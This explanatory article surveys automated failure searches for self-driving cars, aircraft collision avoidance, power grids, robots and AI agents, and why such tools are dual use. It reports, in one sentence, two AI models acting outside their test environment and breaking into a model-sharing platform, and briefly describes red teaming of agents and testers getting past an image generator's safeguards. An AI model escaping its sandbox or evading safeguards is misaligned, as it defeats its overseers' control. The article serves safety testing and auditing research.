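# Dual use of tools that automatically find failures in autonomous systems

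## What are automated failure searches, and why are they called dual use?

An automated failure search is software that looks for the conditions under which an autonomous system behaves dangerously. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts without step-by-step human direction, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, files or email). Engineers run failure searches to find faults before the public does. The software or its results might also help someone who wants the system to fail. Researchers therefore call it dual use, a term for anything that can be used both to protect and to harm.

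A self-driving car might brake reliably for stopped vehicles in almost all circumstances, but fail to brake for a pale lorry stopped in its lane when the late-afternoon sun is just above the lorry and glare washes out the camera image. If the car fails the same way whenever those conditions occur together, engineers have found a failure mode, which is a repeatable way in which a system behaves dangerously under some set of conditions. An audit is a systematic test, run by the developer or an outsider, of whether the car is safe enough to deploy or keep in use. In red teaming, testers attack the car with its owner's permission to find out how it fails.

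Real cases come close to this one. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating poor-visibility crashes that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and suspected that it had missed others because of gaps in Tesla's data. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation is still open. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, groups glare with fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" during driving. The combination of circumstances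 that ends in a crash is rare. NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into Avride, whose system does the driving itself, after crashes in Dallas and Austin. Videos of those crashes show, among other errors, cars failing to slow or stop for slow-moving or stopped vehicles.

### The three parts of a failure search

Any failure search needs a system to test, a score for how bad the system's behaviour is, and a procedure that picks the next test. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal version. The system runs in a simulated environment, and the procedure chooses "disturbances", the features of the environment that testers allow to vary. In the running example, these might be the height of the sun and the position and colour of the lorry. The simulator turns a set of disturbances, x, into a history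 of what happened, f(x). A safety property states what that history must never contain, such as the car touching the lorry, and a failure is any history that violates the property.

The score matters because a record of only "crash" or "no crash" gives the search almost no guidance. Corso and colleagues note that drawing conditions at random becomes inefficient, or even hopeless, when failures are rare. Testers therefore use a score that falls as the system gets closer to failure. In the survey, this score is a cost function, c(x), which testers design so that any value below a threshold ε means the system has failed. For collisions, a common choice is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the run.

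Suppose the car stops 12 metres short of the lorry when the sun is high and 7 metres short when it is low. Neither run is a crash, but comparing them shows that low sun is worse. The procedure keeps the sun low and shifts the lorry slightly, which cuts the gap to 3 metres, and continues making changes until the car hits the lorry. The tester only has to supply inputs and observe outputs, without knowing how the car's software works, which is what "black box" means in the survey's title. The method can therefore be used on systems too complex to analyse directly, but an outsider with a running copy of the system could in principle conduct the same search.

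Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that such a search can serve. Falsification looks for any x that produces a failure. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x), where p(x) models how often each disturbance occurs. Failure probability estimation calculates how often the system would fail overall. The choice of task matters in practice because a search with enough freedom will nearly always find a crash. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, makes this point about systems that act in large and complex spaces, and it looks for the most likely failure so that the result is relevant to designers. For example, no braking software could prevent a lorry from falling off a bridge onto the bonnet, so finding that failure would not help designers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed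 Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the same tension as one between criticality (whether the scenario exposes a failure) and validity (whether it could actually happen).

The same arrangement works for language models with little change. In October 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source toolbox for testing models for tendencies such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. The system to test is a "target" model. An "auditor" model acts out scenarios with it, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. A diagram from Anthropic shows that the auditor can invent the results of the target's tool calls, and can roll a conversation back and continue it differently. The score is the least objective of the three parts, because a conversation has no miss distance to measure and the score depends entirely on how the judge model interprets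 the transcript.

### Harm by chance and harm by intent

Corso and colleagues call the procedure that picks the disturbances an "adversary", although in most of their applications it represents bad luck rather than an attacker. Robotics researchers also use the language of attack. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tests robots on tasks such as grasping and precise insertion by making small changes to the shapes of the objects until the robot fails, although nobody is attacking the robot. The shared vocabulary is convenient, but it blurs the distinction between protecting systems from accidents and protecting them from attacks, two kinds of engineering that have traditionally had separate methods and often separate staff.

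Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define a system as safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty in its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and as secure if it withstands intentional attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If noise might corrupt it, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything changed. But an eavesdropper could alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so to guard against that Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Usage varies, though, and Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a matter of safety.

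Luca Arnaboldi, who teaches cyber security at the University of Birmingham, thinks the separation is a mistake. In *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, Green reports his example of a rock on the road. A safety engineer can estimate how often rocks end up on roads, but nobody can calculate the probability that an attacker will put one there. Once the rock is in place, though, "the effect on the vehicle is identical to an accident". Likewise, the car fails to brake for the stopped lorry whether the lorry broke down or somebody parked it there on purpose.

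The remark is hard to fault on consequences, but it doesn't cover how easily a person could create the conditions. Placing a rock is easy, but anyone who wanted to exploit the sun's glare would have to wait for the right hour and weather.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. Several intentional failures closely resemble unintentional ones. For example, a model may misread an image because the picture is tilted or noisy, or because an attacker altered it. The taxonomy classifies seven of the eleven intentional failures as violating no traditional rule of access or authorisation. In those cases the attacker doesn't have to break in. They send the system an input, as any user might, so knowing which input causes the failure may be much of what they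 lack.

### The dual-use argument

Put together, these points yield a short argument:

1. Developers must find dangerous failure modes before they deploy a system.
2. Only automated search finds enough of them.
3. The output of such a search is a list of conditions that cause harm.
4. Whoever holds that list, or the tool that produced it, can cause the harm.
5. So building and sharing the tool carries a risk.

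The conclusion follows from the claims about the list and its holder. The claims about deployment and search explain why developers cannot avoid the risk simply by not building the tools.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers should look for failures early. Arnaboldi would put more weight on what happens afterwards. In this view, software will break and some attacks will succeed whatever the testers do, so engineers should also design systems to keep working when they fail.

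The claim that only automated search will do is more open to challenge. Waiting for failures to occur in ordinary driving is a poor alternative, because they can be extremely rare in a mature system. Formal verification is a better alternative, because it represents the system as a mathematical model and can prove that no failure exists, which a search cannot do. Corso and colleagues report that it often has difficulty with large problems because it must consider every possible course of events. They describe black-box testing as "often the only feasible option" for large, complex systems, which leaves room for exceptions. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers failure search, formal methods and runtime monitoring (watching a system while it is in use), and a developer could combine all three.

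The task testers set partly determines whether a search produces a list of harmful conditions. Estimating the probability of failure produces a number rather than a list. Falsification may stop after finding one failure, which might be possible only in the simulator. Searching for likely failures produces the most realistic conditions, but these may already occur without anyone arranging them, such as low sun behind a lorry.

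Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. *False Prophets* (2026) examines failures in world models, which are learned simulators of the environment that an AI agent acts in. The paper contains no complete attack on any system, and its ethics statement rates the risk as limited partly because an adversary would still have to identify a suitable failure mode and build a working attack against a specific deployed system. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, similarly marks where attacks are impractical or unrealistic. By contrast, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), which studies AI agents that handle customer service under a company's rules, has an ethics section that places the work "squarely in the 'dual-use' space" and warns that the same techniques could break real systems. The two positions may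 both be right about their own cases, since an adversary who knows that a pattern of weather and traffic is harmful would still struggle to cause it, while causing the harmful condition seems much easier when it is a piece of text that a customer can type.

If all four premises are true, they show only that there is a risk. They don't establish how large it is, how often attackers have used published testing tools, or whether the benefit to defenders is larger. *False Prophets* says that in its own case the benefit significantly outweighs the risk.

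### CADET, a driving audit with a dual-use statement

Developers themselves make this argument in their papers. For example, *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), from a research institute of the carmaker Geely, presents a method for auditing driving planners. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car will go next. The paper starts from a known weakness in planners that learn by imitating recorded driving. If the recorded drivers often slowed down near a particular building, the planner may learn to slow down for the building and give less attention to the vehicle that actually calls for braking.

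CADET looks for such shortcuts in a finished planner without retraining it. It removes each object the planner has perceived, one at a time, and measures how far the planned path moves. Separately, it uses the geometry of the scene to estimate whether each object could physically matter, based on whether it lies in the car's path, how soon the two might collide, and what kind of object it is. The audit score is roughly the object's influence on the plan multiplied by one minus its physical relevance, with an adjustment for influence that varies between conditions such as sun and rain. A high score marks an object that the planner reacts to without good reason. CADET is not a full failure search, because it tests the objects in a given scene and does not look for new scenes, but it still produces a list of a planner's weak points.

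Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 artificial scenes, using a mock planner with two built-in shortcuts, braking for roadside mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. Of the objects CADET flagged, 95% were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of the shortcuts present. The simplest competing method, which flags the objects that change the plan most, found 92%, but only 34% of its flags were correct because it also flagged vehicles that the planner was right to brake for.

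They then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of recorded street scenes. On average, a physically relevant road user had about 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as an irrelevant one. But in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046 on the paper's relative scale). The weakness is concentrated in a few objects, and the usual accuracy measures barely reflect it. The audit measured only changes to the planned path in single frames, and the researchers leave tests in which the planner drives to future work. It therefore does not show that any of the shortcuts would lead to a crash.

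Under the heading "Broader Impact", Guo and colleagues concede that CADET could in principle also identify "exploitable shortcuts in a planner". They present it as a "defensive diagnostic" and release it with the benchmark so that others can measure weaknesses and repair them. They also publish the code and the audit toolkit, and calling the tool defensive does not prevent people who download it from misusing it. A firmer limit is that the method needs access to the planner's internal record of perceived objects. A stranger at the roadside doesn't have that access for a passing car, but anyone can get it for an open planner such as SparseDrive by downloading the planner.

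*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* is more cautious. Its public release omits the details of how the attacks work, but parties whom the attacks might affect can request them. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which stress-tests driving planners in simulation, lists both misuse and false confidence as risks and relies on feasibility and realism checks to limit them. Those checks make the results more useful to an auditor, but they could also help an attacker, because they remove impossible scenarios and leave the ones that somebody might be able to stage.

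## Why do safety audits need an automated search?

Developers can find common failures without an automated search. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a simple textbook driver model through randomly varied simulations of highway traffic, and it crashed in 40% of them. The dual-use argument assumes that developers can't find enough dangerous failures without an automated search. Whether that is true depends on how rare the remaining failures are once engineers have fixed the obvious ones.

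### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each simulated run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n random runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs that figure to drop to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| How often the failure occurs | Random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
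| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If a guided search makes a one-in-a-million failure turn up once in a hundred runs, the tester needs 299 runs instead of about 3 million.

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in n random runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. After three thousand runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, which would be terrible for a manoeuvre that a fleet performs every few minutes.

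Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the self-driving-truck company Torc Robotics, then tested a commercial truck planner. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the testers add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The planner completed 2,000 random runs, about 26 hours of simulation, without a collision. By the 3/n rule, it could still crash in as many as one in about 670 runs. Two guided searches, each trained on 1,000 runs, then caused collisions in 94.6% and 3.1% of 300 further runs.

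The figure of 299 excludes the training runs. The team also tried fifteen configurations of the more aggressive search, at 300 runs each, before choosing one. Even so, the guided searches needed thousands of runs to find what random testing might have needed far more to find.

A truck company could afford three million runs and spread them over many machines. At the speed and computing price that Warner and colleagues report (about 47 seconds a run and $1.20 an hour), they would take about 39,000 machine-hours and cost about $47,000, not counting the simulator itself. But that price covers only one traffic scenario and one version of the software, and testing for a one-in-a-billion failure would cost a thousand times as much. Brute force is therefore a real alternative to automated search for failures as rare as roughly one in a million, but a poor one for rarer failures.

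Some systems do need testing below that level. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure will still happen many times.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

A search that crashes the truck in 94.6% of runs doesn't show that the truck is dangerous, because the search chose the conditions. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, testers use importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of conditions x in ordinary use and q(x) is their probability under the search. The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

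Suppose the car fails to brake for a pale lorry under a low sun once in a million ordinary runs, and the search raises this to one in a hundred by making every failing condition 10,000 times more likely. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 guided runs, the tester sees about 100 failures, whose weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by the number of runs gives the original rate of one in a million. This estimate would typically be off by about 10%. Random testing would need around 100 million runs to be as accurate.

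A search that favours some failures and neglects others can make the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose the car also fails in heavy road spray, four times in a million runs, and the search hardly ever tries spray. The tester will usually report a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is five in a million. Yang and colleagues show that the estimate is correct on average as long as the search gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. But if that chance is tiny, the failure will probably be missing from the sample, and the weights the tester does see will be steady enough to make the estimate look reliable.

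Their own method applies importance sampling to language models. It alters a copy of the model to make a chosen rare output more common, samples from the copy, and reweights the results to correct for the change. They tested it on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included. On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is crude, but 128 random samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

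Both models are small by current standards, and most of the gain comes from events that are easy to verify, such as whether particular words appear. The method also requires the model's weights and produces a version of the model altered to fail more often, so it is worth restricting access to that version.

All of this assumes that p, the natural probability, is known. Warner and colleagues used a deliberately pessimistic limit on the size of sensor errors instead of measuring real ones, so their results are better evidence of whether the planner meets a specification than of how many crashes to expect per mile. The problem is worse with attackers, because they choose the conditions and have no natural frequency. *SCARCE* (2026) treats the share of hostile users as an adjustable number and estimates how often a language model would break its safety policy at each level. These estimates are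 useful for planning, but they are only as good as the guess about how many users are hostile.

### What other kinds of testing miss

A search can vary only the features that somebody built into the simulator, so engineers need road tests, with real glare, sensors and drivers, to find out what they left out. But road testing is slow. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one, and a major software change would put much of that evidence in doubt. Warner and colleagues consider road testing too dangerous and expensive to rely on for full coverage.

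Human red teams are good at noticing problems that nobody had thought to measure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who found that GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's own voice. An automated search for harmful text would not have caught that. Other testers found visual stand-ins for sexual content that got past the defences of the image generator DALL-E. But people can't make millions of attempts, and their findings can go out of date when the developer changes the model or adds safeguards. OpenAI also uses human findings as seeds for automated tests, which seems better than choosing between the two.

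Incident reports describe real harm, but they come after it and depend on somebody reporting it, and the record may have gaps, as Tesla's crash data did. AI developers present a similar problem. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who handled the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

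Formal proof is the only alternative that could make searching unnecessary, and it has advanced quickly for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which search for failures by feeding a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and a separate program checked the proofs. If the mathematical model of the computer is accurate, no further search could find an input under that size that stops those programs from finishing normally.

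EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells formal verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what to prove. "The program does not crash" is easy to state precisely, but "the car brakes for stopped vehicles" is much harder because somebody would have to define, in terms of camera pixels, every image that contains a stopped vehicle.

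Learned systems pose a further difficulty. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that training fits a model's internal structure to data, so developers have no blueprint of its logic to reason from. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine hard guarantees against the worst events with estimates of how likely other events are. For now, developers of advanced AI can offer few such guarantees. Auditors could still use proofs to verify the conventional code around a learned planner, such as an emergency-braking rule, and concentrate the search on the learned part.

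### When a search finds nothing

The main objection to automated search is that a bad search creates false confidence. A developer runs it, finds no failures, and ships the system with a clean report. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these results because it assumes random runs. Three hundred guided runs without a failure may only mean that the search tested the wrong scenarios.

The truck study shows how easily this could happen. After a single training setting was changed, the more aggressive search caused a collision in 3% of runs, down from 96%. The badly tuned version might have found nothing against a slightly better planner. Even the well-tuned version tended to find the same kind of crash over and over.

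In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study auditors who choose each test based on earlier results and stop whenever they like. Conventional significance tests aren't valid for such audits, because an auditor who keeps checking will eventually get a "significant" result by luck.

Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the agreed standard requires the system to answer correctly at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, and bets that the true figure there is 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Four wrong answers and five right ones bring the stake to about 23. If the system met the standard everywhere, no choice of bets could make the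 stake grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. An auditor whose stake reaches 20 can therefore declare a failure with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, regardless of how they chose the cases or when they stopped.

A pass is harder to interpret. After an agreed minimum number of cases, the auditor also starts betting that the groups being examined do meet the standard. Winning that bet shows that this auditor's strategy isn't leading to a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is evidence about the system as a whole only if the strategy would eventually home in on a failing group whenever one exists, and then only as the minimum number of cases grows without limit.

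In one experiment, the researchers gave a simulated model a weakness in chemistry questions. Auditors who followed a fixed plan frequently passed the model. Auditors who adapted as they went did substantially better, and 15 to 25 cases were enough for one who already knew where the weakness was. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

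So the guarantee is strong when the audit raises an alarm but conditional when the system passes. In these experiments, it also covered only fairly common problems, where the failing group made up at least 5% of all cases. A failure that happens only when a car is behind a pale lorry under a low sun would be far too rare to be covered. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses rare failures with an importance-sampling estimate whose error bound holds for a limited number of runs.

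Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work. Developers can check a search by planting known faults and seeing whether it finds them, as Guo and colleagues did with the two shortcuts in CADET's mock planner. If a developer reports that a search found no failures but hasn't done any check like this, others have to take the quality of the search on trust.

### What the rules require

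*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act now requires adversarial testing and incident reporting for the most capable general-purpose AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

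A duty to test adversarially differs from a duty to find rare failures. A developer could presumably meet much of the first duty with human red teams, but finding an attack that works doesn't show how often the system fails. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to calling for a failure rate. Touzet and colleagues note that it calls on signatories to model systemic risks, and they define this modelling to include estimating how likely each harm is.

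Many robots and other physical products will face the Act's high-risk rules later, if those rules apply to them at all. 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Vehicle regulators test a car against a range of traffic scenarios. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, has a framework for this called the New Assessment/Test Method. *Red Team, Standing By*, a post by the engineering company Critical Software, describes it as combining simulation, test-track validation and trials on public roads. A fixed list of scenarios can't contain a combination that nobody has thought of, so manufacturers have a reason to search beyond it. Some already do. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests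 automated driving, said they use rare-event sampling in their scenario testing. Their main complaint was that realistic traffic has too many features to vary at once.

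## How do the tools find failures in vehicles, robots and power grids?

Driving and flying unfold over time, so the tools often have to search for a whole sequence of disturbances. If a simulated pedestrian can make any of ten movements each second, there are ten billion possible ten-second walks, and perhaps only a handful end in a collision. No tester can try them all, so the tools use the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next.

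### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a game that the environment plays against the system, one move at a time. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation and earns a reward. At every time step, a learning program picks a disturbance, x, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. The simulator moves forward from its current state, s, and the program receives one of three rewards:

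- **During the run:** log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely that disturbance is in that state.
- **At the end, if the system failed:** a fixed bonus.
- **At the end, if it didn't fail:** −d, where d is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total is the most likely one. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then looks for more likely ways to cause it.

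Suppose a pedestrian can end up in front of the car in two ways. One is to drift sideways for six steps, each with a probability of one half. The natural logs of those probabilities add up to a score of about −4.2. The other is a sudden leap with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which scores about −9.2. Both earn the bonus, so the search chooses the drift because its score is higher.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

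The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the researchers couldn't see its internal state. They instead controlled the simulator through its random seeds, the numbers that determine what a random number generator produces. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search could return to any moment in a promising encounter by replaying the seeds up to that point, then try different seeds from there. It spent most of its time on the branches that had scored best, but also explored some it had rarely tried.

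The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. As in the truck study, these figures are not accident rates, and the encounters also began with aircraft already likely to come close.

In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so the aircraft that ACAS X had told to climb started its climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages between the aircraft led ACAS X to give all three the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

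Other failures needed manoeuvres so abrupt that pilots would hardly ever make them. Alerting pilots earlier might prevent some of these failures, but it would also cause more unnecessary alerts, so the developers had to balance the two.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other didn't. Across 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. This agrees with large random simulations in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. The same comparison could help any developer check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

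The stress tests contributed to the safety case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The researchers released their search code as open source. Others have used the method on flight management systems, the software that plans and predicts an aircraft's route. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), supported by the manufacturer GE, shows a predicted turn that continued about three nautical miles past where it should have ended.

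### Finding many failures and repairing the design

If a designer fixes only the most likely failure, another may take its place. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) therefore looks for many failures at once and adjusts the design during the search.

The method has four parts. The designer can set the design parameters, x, such as the output of each generator in a power grid, but can't control the outside conditions, y, such as which transmission lines are down. A simulator, S, works out how the system behaves given x and y, and a cost function, J, scores that behaviour, with higher scores for worse outcomes. For the grid, J combines the cost of generating power with penalties for breaking voltage and power limits.

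The search looks for conditions with a high risk-adjusted cost:

J(S(x, y)) + log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability density of the conditions y, which the method treats as continuous. Its logarithm falls as conditions become rarer, so a very unlikely disaster has to be very severe to score highly. An attacker who could set y directly would have less reason to care about p(y).

Suppose each line in a grid has a 5% chance of failing, the figure Dawson and Fan use. Losing one particular line gives a cost of 10, and losing three particular lines gives a cost of 14. Ignoring the lines that don't fail, the logarithms of the probabilities are about −3 and −9, so the risk-adjusted costs are 7 and 5. The single outage ranks higher, although the triple outage does more damage. But the ranking depends on the scale of J. If the designer doubled every cost, the triple outage would rank higher (19 against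 17), so someone has to decide how much weight to give severity relative to likelihood.

An ordinary optimiser would look for the one set of conditions with the highest score. In practice, it usually climbs to the nearest peak and stops there, like a walker in fog who takes the first hilltop for the summit. Dawson and Fan instead draw samples, so that each set of conditions appears in proportion to

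p(y) × e^J(S(x, y))

This is e raised to the power of the risk-adjusted cost. In the grid example, both outages would appear, but the single one would appear about seven times as often as the triple one.

To draw the samples, the program makes a small random change to the conditions and compares the scores before and after. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so that it can move from one kind of failure to another. The program runs several of these searches in parallel from different starting points.

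A faster version uses a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in each input would affect the outcome. The program can then steer its random changes towards worse outcomes. This version needs more access to the simulator than adaptive stress testing does, because the program has to trace the calculation through it.

The full algorithm alternates between breaking the design and repairing it:

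1. Draw a set of candidate designs and a set of candidate failures from their starting distributions.
2. Sample new designs, favouring those with a low average cost across the current failures.
3. Take the design that copes best, and sample new failures against it.
4. Repeat the two sampling steps for a fixed number of rounds, then return the best design and the failures that still trouble it most.

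The alternation matters because a list of failures goes out of date once the designer fixes them. A design that passes every test on an old list may have new weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

Dawson and Fan tried the method on five problems.

| Problem | What the designer sets | What varies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation of 5 or 10 drones | Flight paths | Wind and the strength of the links between drones | The group comes close to losing contact |
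| Search by 6 or 12 robots | The searchers' paths | The paths of 10 or 20 hiding robots | A hider escapes detection |
| Power grid with 14 or 57 nodes | Generator output | Transmission-line outages | Voltage or power goes outside its limits |
| Ground avoidance for an F-16 jet | The flight controller | Starting altitude, angle and rotation | The jet hits the ground |
| Robot arm pushing an object aside | How high and how hard to push | The object's size, weight, balance and friction | The object tips over |

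They compared each design's performance on the predicted failures with its performance in 100,000 randomly drawn cases, to test whether the predicted failures were a fair guide. They did the same for two competing methods. One improved the design against random conditions, and the other alternated between optimising the failures and optimising the design.

On the drone formation and power grid problems, the results of both competing methods wrongly suggested that every predicted failure had been repaired, but the random cases still included a long tail of bad outcomes. A badly tuned search could have given the same false confidence in the truck study, but here it came from searching too few kinds of failure. Dawson and Fan's predictions matched the worst outcomes in the random cases much better.

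By the 3/n rule, a check of 100,000 random cases can easily miss a failure that occurs less than about once in 33,000. The comparison is therefore good evidence that sampling finds moderately rare failures that optimisers miss, but it provides little evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

On the grid, the repaired designs cost more to run in good conditions but held up much better in bad ones. Designing against random conditions sometimes gave a lower average cost, probably because it concentrated on ordinary cases. Dawson and Fan suggest mixing the two kinds of test. The differentiable version needed less than half as many rounds as the simpler one, but calculating the gradients typically made the simulation two to three times slower, so this version was worthwhile mainly on the larger problems.

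### Newer ways to sample and explain failures

More recent work trains diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, to turn random noise into conditions that cause a crash. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares this approach with the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the conditions that gave the worst results.

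The comparison uses two measures besides the crash rate. Density is how closely the generated crashes match the common kinds of real failure in the simulator, and coverage is how much of the full variety of real failures they include. In one comparison, the diffusion model scored 0.96 for density and 0.90 for coverage, while the older method scored 0.67 and 0.48. In a scenario where failures were widely scattered, about 21% of the diffusion model's samples ended in a crash and none of the older method's did. The older method produced more crashes in one of the other scenarios.

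These measures need a reference set of failures, which the researchers obtained by random simulation, so the results are less convincing for failures that random testing can't find. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compresses such models into faster ones and uses the faster models to build a driving planner that crashes less often.

Engineers can't easily act on a long list of failures unless they know what caused them. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes a method for working out which conditions caused a failure. Suppose a simulated car hits a pale lorry under a low sun. If the crash still happens with a shorter lorry but not with a higher sun, the sun's height is part of the cause and the lorry's length isn't. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*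 (2026) extends this analysis to conditions that vary smoothly, such as the sun's height. In tests on driving systems, the extended method guided the search for explanations better than earlier methods.

Engineers can also work backwards from failures that have already happened. Dawson's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Breaking things so you don’t have to*, applies a diagnosis method to data from scheduling failures in a nationwide air transport network.

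### What the simulator leaves out

Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method, like any search in simulation, can find only failures that the simulator models, and that it needs an estimate of how likely different conditions are.

Their robot-arm test shows that a crude simulator can still be useful. The simulator treated the object as a cylinder on a flat surface, so it couldn't predict that a rough patch on the table might catch the object's edge. It could also predict falls that wouldn't really happen. Even so, the repair worked on a real robot arm, which knocked a bottle over with the original plan but pushed it aside without tipping it after the repair.

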